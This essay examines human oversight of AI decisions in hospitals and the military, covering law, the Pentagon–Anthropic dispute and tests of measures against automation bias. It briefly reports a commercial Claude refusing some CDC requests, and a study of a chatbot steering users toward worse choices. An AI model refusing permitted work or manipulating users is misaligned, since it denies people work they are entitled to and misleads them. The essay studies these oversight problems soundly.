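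The researchers have not settled which attributes an algorithm should copy. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that "we need to understand what to align to". McVay and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could in future represent a patient's own priorities in medical decisions. That would suit a choice about one person's treatment, but it cannot determine which of two casualties should get an ambulance they both want.

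For those choices, a medical command could fix the weight of merit and affiliation across all profiles, at zero if it wants only medical need to count, and let profiles differ on questions such as whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found. Those decisions also affect who survives, so the command would still have to decide how much variation between medics its patients should accept.

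## Laws and directives that require human oversight

European law, Pentagon policy and American medical regulation all call for human oversight of some AI systems used by armies or hospitals. Governments have also argued for more than ten years about rules for weapons that attack without human approval. The existing laws and policies apply to different people and carry different consequences for breaking them. None of them sets a minimum share of AI errors that human overseers must catch, or expressly requires an institution to measure that share.

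### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most demanding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In medicine, these include software that triages emergency patients and many AI products that are medical devices. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

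Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Holbrook's participants knew that the robot could make mistakes and still deferred to it, and 20 hours of training on AI did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's trial from bad suggestions. A hospital could buy a triage system with a clear account of its limits, teach its nurses about automation bias, and still find that they had approved all 50 of the wrong recommendations among 1,000. A regulator might argue that this was not effective oversight, but Article 14 sets no numerical standard for judging it. The article also does not mention the opposite error of rejecting correct recommendations. A nurse who rejected 200 of them would be using a power that the article requires the developer to give her.

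The Act is more specific about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check helps less when fewer false matches can be detected from the images. Suppose each checker independently recognises 60% of the detectable false matches. If all false matches are detectable, a second checker cuts the share missed from 40% to 16%. If only 30% are detectable, the share falls from 82% to 75%.

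Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A civilian ambulance service that used a triage algorithm would therefore have to follow Article 14, but an army with its own version would not. The high-risk list covers software that prices health insurance or helps public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare, but it does not clearly cover a private insurer's forecast of how many days of nursing a patient needs. The American Medicare rules do address such forecasts.

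### Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. It does not ban them or require a human in the loop. For example, a commander might exercise appropriate judgment by choosing the area and hours in which a weapon may attack enemy radars, without approving each strike.

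Most of the directive's safeguards apply before anyone uses the weapon. Developers must test it under realistic conditions and give it controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. This is close to reasoned skepticism, since reliance on the weapon has to rest on evidence. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and some weapons are exempt from it. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks that leave people little time to react. This exemption appears to cover the Patriot missile system, which killed three allied airmen in 2003.

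The directive covers weapons, not the software that helps people choose targets. If a planner picks a site from Maven's suggestions and fires a cruise missile at it, the senior review does not apply, because the planner has not used an autonomous weapon.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, senior oversight of uses with grave consequences, and training to help people who use military AI or approve its use avoid automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

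### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons have sought them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

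A majority cannot adopt binding rules, because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The ICRC also cited a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

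The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Unlike a rule requiring human supervision, such a ban would work even if operators were inattentive. But it would not cover most of the systems that have caused controversy so far. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. A target list like Lavender's falls outside that description if an officer approves each name, even if he takes only 20 seconds. A treaty with this definition could encourage armies to add a nominal approver to a weapon that would otherwise be illegal.

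Until states agree on new rules, the ordinary laws of war apply. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever technology is involved.

### American guidance on clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so the FDA still reviews AI for mammograms.

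In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave clinicians one specific answer instead of several options, or advised them when they had little time to think. The agency did so partly because of automation bias, reasoning that clinicians are more likely to over-rely on such software. Devices usually need the FDA's review before sale.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this position. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Over-reliance and time pressure now matter mainly in judging whether the clinician can review the basis for the advice.

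A good argument for the change is that, if only one antibiotic is suitable for a patient, a list that includes two unsuitable ones gives the doctor more to read and another chance to choose badly. But the software may be wrong that there is only one suitable option. It will then display its single answer in the same way, and the doctor has to notice the missing alternative herself. The condition also depends on whether she can review the software's reasons, but in practice reviewing them often does not help. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model.

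### What happens if the check fails

| Text | Who must do what | Must anyone measure the catch rate? | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers make oversight possible; users assign trained people to it | No | Companies that breach their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Directive 3000.09 | Developers test weapons; senior officials review them; commanders and operators use judgement | No, but developers must test the weapon realistically | The directive sets no penalty of its own; military law applies |
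| Political Declaration | Endorsing states train users and test systems | No | None in law |
| UN talks | Experts develop an instrument by 2028 | Undecided | The existing laws of war apply |
| FDA guidance | Developers let clinicians review the basis for advice, or comply with the device rules | No, but the FDA can ask for studies of how clinicians use a device | The FDA can act against a developer that sells an unauthorised device |

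The penalties are mostly for failing to design, test or staff the system properly. If a hospital has met those duties and its nurse approves a wrong recommendation, the hospital may have broken none of these rules, although the patient might still sue for negligence. The AI Act requires developers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. They could use this monitoring to compare reviewers' approvals with patient outcomes, but the Act does not require them to count the errors that reviewers missed. Without that count, hospitals and regulators cannot tell whether the required human reviewer reduces errors or adds to them.

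### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy arguing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfectly aligned AI. In a section on responsible AI, he promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The same section tells officials to include a clause permitting "any lawful use" in every contract the department signs to buy AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

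The strategy left Directive 3000.09 in place, and the clause does not permit unlawful attacks. But neither the directive nor the laws of war require a person to approve every strike, so a fully autonomous weapon can be a lawful use. Under the clause, only the Pentagon can decide that a model is too unreliable for such a weapon. It can assess reliability, since the court found that the department tests each new version of Claude before approving it for operations.

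Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons complained that the strategy treats governance requirements as obstacles to adopting AI quickly. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they asked inspectors general to investigate the Minab strike and the false report on the Chinese ship. Neither case shows what the strategy changed. The Minab record had been wrong for years before Hegseth signed the strategy.

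### Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons

The demand for unrestricted use led to a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic's terms for defence work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons partly by citing reliability. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer may well know more about such failures than its customer, although the customer knows more about combat. For the limit to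 count as reasoned skepticism, Anthropic would also have to state what evidence would lead it to lift the ban. The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that removing the limits would contradict its values, and better test results would not answer that objection.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no wish to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a private company having a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander under attack might not have time for that call. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude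 during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of critical software creates operational uncertainty.

On 27 February 2026, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March under two statutes.

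### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results conflict. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the first. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the statute, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary, did not fit the company. She also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

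On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, two to one. The statute at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude not to perform certain tasks to be manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

The second designation therefore remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

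The courts were partly considering different kinds of limit. Judge Lin described the ban on autonomous warfare as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The appeals court emphasised restrictions from training, which can stop a model from doing a task even if the contract allows it. That concern has some basis, because in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to resolve the problem. An agency that depends on a model needs to know about such refusals as well as its wrong answers, and testing can reveal both.

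Each side also used Claude's unpredictability to support its case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Unpredictability is a reason to test any such model carefully, but that applies equally to competitors whose terms the Pentagon prefers. It is also a reason, as Anthropic argued, not to let a model choose human targets alone.

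The ruling may affect how openly other developers describe the limits of their products. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that developers will avoid safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist a company for safeguards it dislikes. A developer could respond by saying less about its model's weaknesses, which would deprive military users of information they need to calibrate their trust. The Pentagon's supporters can answer that a developer may still publish its test results and let the customer decide.

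### Whether human approval protects anyone

Campaigners for mandatory human control have reasons beyond catching errors. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when or where. Yet an attacker has to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such a complex assessment. It also asks who would be accountable for the result. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

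Requiring a person's approval is not enough to ensure human control. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval might not ensure human control. The critics argue that a recorded approval is evidence only that someone pressed a button. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials in 1.2 seconds each, and several people approved the target at Minab. Someone can accept this argument against nominal control and consistently demand stricter human control.

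Balis and O’Neill (2022) wrote *Trust in AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They call the traditional insistence on meaningful human control "no longer an adequate response", because AI is advancing quickly and will be present throughout military command. They argue that more oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse, and that armed forces should instead build appropriate trust in a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and in the organisation around it. To do so, armed forces would have to change how they train commanders and organise headquarters.

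The Minab case supports part of this argument, because the error there was in an input, the old database record. But Balis and O'Neill also want commanders who can challenge their artificial teammates. A commander can do that only if she has the authority to reject a recommendation and enough time to examine it, so their proposal still depends on a form of human control. They wrote in 2022 about AI in command decisions generally and did not try to settle the legal and ethical questions that concern campaigners.

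Accountability is a weaker reason for requiring human approval when the reviewer could not have caught the error, because naming her as the responsible person may protect the developer and the commander more than the victim. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Human approval can still protect people, regardless of how many errors reviewers catch, because it limits how fast an institution can act. The size of that effect depends on how long each approval takes, and a rule that only requires a person to approve every strike allows an approval to take 20 seconds or half an hour.

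## Deployment measures tested against over-reliance

The law largely leaves it to hospitals, insurers and armies to make human review effective. They can change when a reviewer sees the system's advice, what else she sees with it, and which cases she reviews. Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly on members of the public making low-stakes decisions, and some results conflict.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

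Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think about a case before they accept an answer. For example, a reviewer who records her own answer first can compare it with the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs on 199 American adults. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to save the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI advised them and was correct 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Two other designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

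| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. These figures imply that when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues likewise note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower total accuracy with any system that was right more than about 79% of the time. An agency might still accept lower accuracy if following wrong advice was worse than rejecting correct advice.

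Forcing designs also take time and can lose users' goodwill. For a nurse who sees 100 patients, a 30-second wait per patient adds 50 minutes to the shift. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the system more tended to perform worse. A hospital that chose a design based on staff preference could therefore choose badly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can itself reduce performance.

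Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested defences against a chatbot that steered 150 people's choices, for example towards a more expensive, lower-rated hotel. A plain warning at the moment of steering cut the share of steered choices that people accepted from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other two. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study of decisions about mental health emergencies in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, mentions work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

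The designs differ enough to explain some of the conflict. Buçinca's forcing functions delayed the advice, whereas the written reply gave people an extra task while the chatbot was already steering them. But answering before seeing the advice is not enough on its own, since Holbrook's participants did so and still usually deferred to the robot when it disagreed.

Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice is useful even if it doesn't change the decision, because the institution can then count how often the advice turned right answers into wrong ones. The record should include the person's confidence, since AI output can change that without changing the answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, their main reason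 was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Earlier work with an AI may also influence the first answer. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors without it.

### Explanations, confidence scores and training

Image-based explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model, although explanations are meant to help reviewers find flaws in bad advice. *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. But when Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants solve mazes with a simulated AI, explanations reduced over-reliance if they made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze. By that reasoning, a kidney recommendation that links to the date each patient joined the waiting list is more useful than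 one with a paragraph of reasons, because an official can check the date in seconds.

Displaying the system's uncertainty should direct attention to the doubtful cases. In one of Buçinca's designs, a message gave the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of information searches, which found that a model could reduce over-reliance by writing "I'm not sure". Neither result is much evidence of how a nurse would respond to a percentage beside every name, though the display costs almost nothing.

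The evidence for training is also mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes, and another study in which such training did not help medical students. Neither study involved AI. In *AI Watchdog*, a briefing before the conversation lowered the share of steered choices people accepted to about 60%, but the drop could have been due to chance. The warning at the moment of decision therefore has better support. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, but nobody has shown that their training was the reason.

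Trainers could also have people practise on errors. Liu and colleagues suggest giving medical students AI-generated lists of diagnoses that include plausible but physiologically impossible ones, and having residents state their own reasoning before they see the AI's. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) propose that armed forces monitor operators as continuously as they monitor the software, a practice they already follow with aircrew. None of these writers reports testing these proposals.

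### Withholding advice

An AI system that gives no advice where it performs poorly cannot mislead users with bad recommendations in those cases. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 study of this approach, which they present as a way to reduce automation bias. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how withholding some advice affects people's acceptance of the rest. They had 455 people make eight financial decisions with help from an AI. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the decisions. They then compared how often each group accepted advice on the last two decisions, where everyone received it.

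Among people who rated themselves as financially expert, acceptance of advice was 53% in the group whose adviser had sometimes withheld it and 38% in the group whose adviser had not. Among everyone else, it was 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have found an adviser that did not comment on everything less tiring. Withholding some advice could help with doctors who ignore good advice.

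The same result raises a concern about over-reliance, because the experts became more receptive to advice although the AI was no more selective about quality than before. Participants had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, but the researchers withheld advice at random. Because all the advice was sound, the experiment could not show whether the experts would also have accepted more bad advice. A hospital that tells its staff that a system gives advice only when it is reliable needs to have tested that claim.

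Staff also need to tell withheld advice from an all-clear, so a screen that reads "not assessed" is safer than a blank one. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to announce, compared with 97% for people without the aid.

### Passing cases to whoever judges them better

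In 2023 researchers at Google published CoDoC, a program that decides case by case whether to use a diagnostic AI's answer or a clinician's. It uses past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, to find the score ranges in which clinicians did better than the AI. It then refers new cases in those ranges to a clinician. On past British breast-screening records, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two-reader process, with no more missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. Because the test used existing records, it could not show how clinicians would change their behaviour in response to the program.

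CoDoC's method differs from handing over every case the AI is unsure about. If a model is right 65% of the time on cases where its score is near the middle of its range, and radiologists are right 60% of the time on those cases, handing them over adds errors and work. Deferral also removes human review from the remaining cases, so nobody catches the AI's errors there.

### Sweden's MASAI trial

MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden's public screening programme, used an AI score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes, one radiologist read images scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the software also gave the MASAI radiologists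 decision support as they read.

The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. They also did 44% less reading with the software, with no significant rise in false positives. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next appointment, are the trial's best measure of errors of omission. In the latest results, they were 12% less common in the AI group. This difference could be chance, but the trial aimed only to show that AI-supported reading was not worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group, which was statistically significant. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

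The trial provides much stronger evidence than any laboratory study of reliance, because it involved real patients and counted the cancers that everyone missed. But it changed both the number of readers and the advice they saw, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The results also come from one version of the software. On Norwegian images, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, an update would therefore change which women get a second reader. Both versions gave a 10 to only about 45% of the interval cancers, so more than half would have gone to a single reader. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received an update.

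A hospital could not use the screening scheme to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. MASAI's score predicts cancer, which biopsies and later diagnoses can confirm, but no later outcome shows whether a bed allocation gave the right weight to need. For the same reason, CoDoC could not learn whether the AI or the clinician had judged that weight better. The large majority of screening cases are also easy and need little attention, whereas any choice between two patients for one bed may need careful thought. Institutions could assign more reviewers when the stakes are high, for instance when a decision is irreversible or the patient has objected. This would not depend on a model's estimate of its own moral reliability, but nobody appears to have tested it.

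### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Airports test how well their baggage screeners detect threats using threat image projection. The software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and alerts the screener if she misses it. The airport can then measure what share of threats she finds without waiting for a real one. An agency could do the same with AI advice by putting recommendations it knows are wrong in a reviewer's queue.

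Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but a different 50 would have given a somewhat different figure. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% range as

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Planted errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
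|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 172 of 200 | 86% | 81% to 90% |

An agency that requires reviewers to catch 80% of errors cannot conclude that they meet the standard because they caught 40 out of 50 in a test, since they may still be missing a third of all errors. If 40 is the passing score, a team with a true catch rate of 70% will pass about 8% of the time, and a team with a true rate of exactly 80% will fail about 42% of the time. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 80%, the agency should require 46 out of 50, or 172 out of 200. It should decide before testing whether the 80% standard applies to the estimated rate or to the lower end of its confidence interval. Otherwise, a manager under pressure could choose whichever lets the system pass.

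The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for whether the planted errors resemble real ones, and crude errors will inflate any reviewer's catch rate. If five people reviewed ten errors each and differ in skill, the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives. Planting errors can also change how reviewers behave. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. A reviewer who sees a planted error every hour may therefore catch a larger share of errors than if she saw a real one every month. The agency should also include recommendations it has verified as correct, to measure the false override rate.

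Planting a false recommendation to stop a patient's treatment is more dangerous than planting a picture of a threat in airport screening, because someone might act on the recommendation. Hospitals and armies should therefore use simulated files, or block the order automatically before it takes effect. They also can't plant a wrong weighing of two lives, because the method is limited to errors that the agency can define, such as a wrong waiting time, a missed withdrawal of consent, an outdated satellite image or a breach of its own written policy.

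### Generating options instead of choosing

French and Lindsay argue that military AI should never make decisions or offer only one course of action, because a single option becomes "the voice of authority". They want it to generate several options with the pros and cons of each, remind troops of the rules of engagement, and report neutral facts. Their example is Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005 after a bomb had killed one of their own. The Marines failed to notice that a civilian car was riding too high to be carrying heavy explosives. Software could have pointed this out without recommending anything. A list of options might also help a frightened or angry soldier who sees only two choices, and choosing from it keeps people practiced in making ethical decisions.

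One objection to giving commanders a list of options is that whoever writes the list steers the choice. If the options are to bomb a house at dawn, at noon or with a smaller bomb, the list leaves out the possibility that the house is not a legitimate target. A planner at Minab could have received a dozen strike options for the school and still had no reason to doubt the record. The order and wording of the options also matter, given how much small changes in a question alter language models' own answers. French and Lindsay accept that programmers would have to decide how the software balances strategic and tactical aims when it generates options. That decision is a value judgement, and the commander may never see it.

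Buçinca's experiment gives some support to the objection, although she and her colleagues did not design it to test it. Their simulated AI always displayed four replacements for an ingredient. When it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate, all four were replacements for the wrong ingredient, so having several options gave no protection against the error. People who saw the list immediately followed the mistake 64% of the time.

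A better list would include waiting, doing nothing, and checking the fact that the other options depend on. Commanders could also write down their own options before seeing the software's. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) goes further, arguing that even cognitive forcing centers on the machine's recommendation and proposing software that gives evidence for and against the possibilities a person is considering. Armies could test any of these designs by leaving experts' preferred option off the list and counting how many officers add it. French and Lindsay report no such test, so the option generator remains a reasoned proposal.

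### A worked deployment decision

Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads each emergency patient's symptoms and vital signs and recommends who can safely wait two hours. A nurse makes the final decision. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that an institution name an indicator to watch, a person responsible, a limit and a response for each point where such a system could cause harm. They say nobody has yet validated their scheme prospectively. The table applies a similar approach to this software.

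| Step | How well tested |
|---|---|
| Define the task and weigh the errors | A value choice, which no experiment can settle |
| Compare nurses with and without the software | Tested in other tasks, often without an unaided group |
| Have nurses record their own answer first | Tested on the public, with mixed results |
| Withhold advice outside the tested conditions | Effect on acceptance tested in financial decisions, not in triage |
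| Follow patients' outcomes | MASAI did this in a trial; its value as a routine safeguard is unproven |
| Suspend the software at a preset result | Reasoned proposal |

The hospital first limits the software to predicting whether a patient will need emergency treatment within two hours, which the hospital can check later. The software does not judge who deserves to go first. Clinicians and patient representatives decide that leaving an urgent patient to wait is 20 times as bad as hurrying someone who could have waited.

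For the test, the hospital first runs the software with its output hidden from nurses and finds that of every 1,000 patients it rates as able to wait, 40 cannot wait. Nurses then judge such patients with and without the software's advice, in simulated shifts at normal speed. The results and all other numbers in this example are invented.

| Per 1,000 patients | Urgent patients left waiting | Others hurried | Weighted total |
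|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40 | 0 | 800 |
| Nurses alone | 15 | 60 | 360 |
| Nurses with the software | 10 | 48 | 248 |

Nurses rejected 150 of the 200 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 75%, with an interval of about 69% to 80%. Even at 69%, the weighted total would be about 300, still better than for nurses alone, although the nurses-alone figure is also an estimate. A rule requiring an 80% catch rate would have rejected the software and left patients worse off. Comparison with unaided nurses is therefore the better standard, and the catch rate is useful for finding out what has gone wrong if the total rises. The hospital would also need a separate test for patients the software classifies as urgent.

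The hospital then limits the software to adults, because the test included too few children, and the software displays "not assessed" for anyone else. Nurses enter their own judgement first. The supplier cannot install a new version until the hospital has repeated the test. The hospital introduces the software in phases, as Christianson and colleagues recommend for military AI, starting with the day shift, when a senior doctor is present.

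Once the software is in use, the hospital has to check the records of all 3,000 patients a month whom the software and the nurse agree can wait. A random sample of 200 would include only about two who should not have waited, too few to reveal a change. The hospital expects about 33 of the 3,000 to need emergency treatment within two hours, compared with about 49 if nurses worked alone. Clinicians who do not know what the software recommended also read a random sample of files to find patients whom this check misses, such as those who gave up and went home.

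The hospital suspends the software if the monthly count reaches 46. If nothing has changed, the count will reach 46 by chance in about 2% of months. If performance slips to the level of nurses alone, it will reach 46 in about 69% of months, and almost certainly at least once within three months. A monthly count is too slow to catch a sudden fault, so the senior nurse on duty can also switch the software off at once, without asking the supplier. Nurses work one shift a month without the software, because the hospital can suspend it safely only if they can still do the job themselves.
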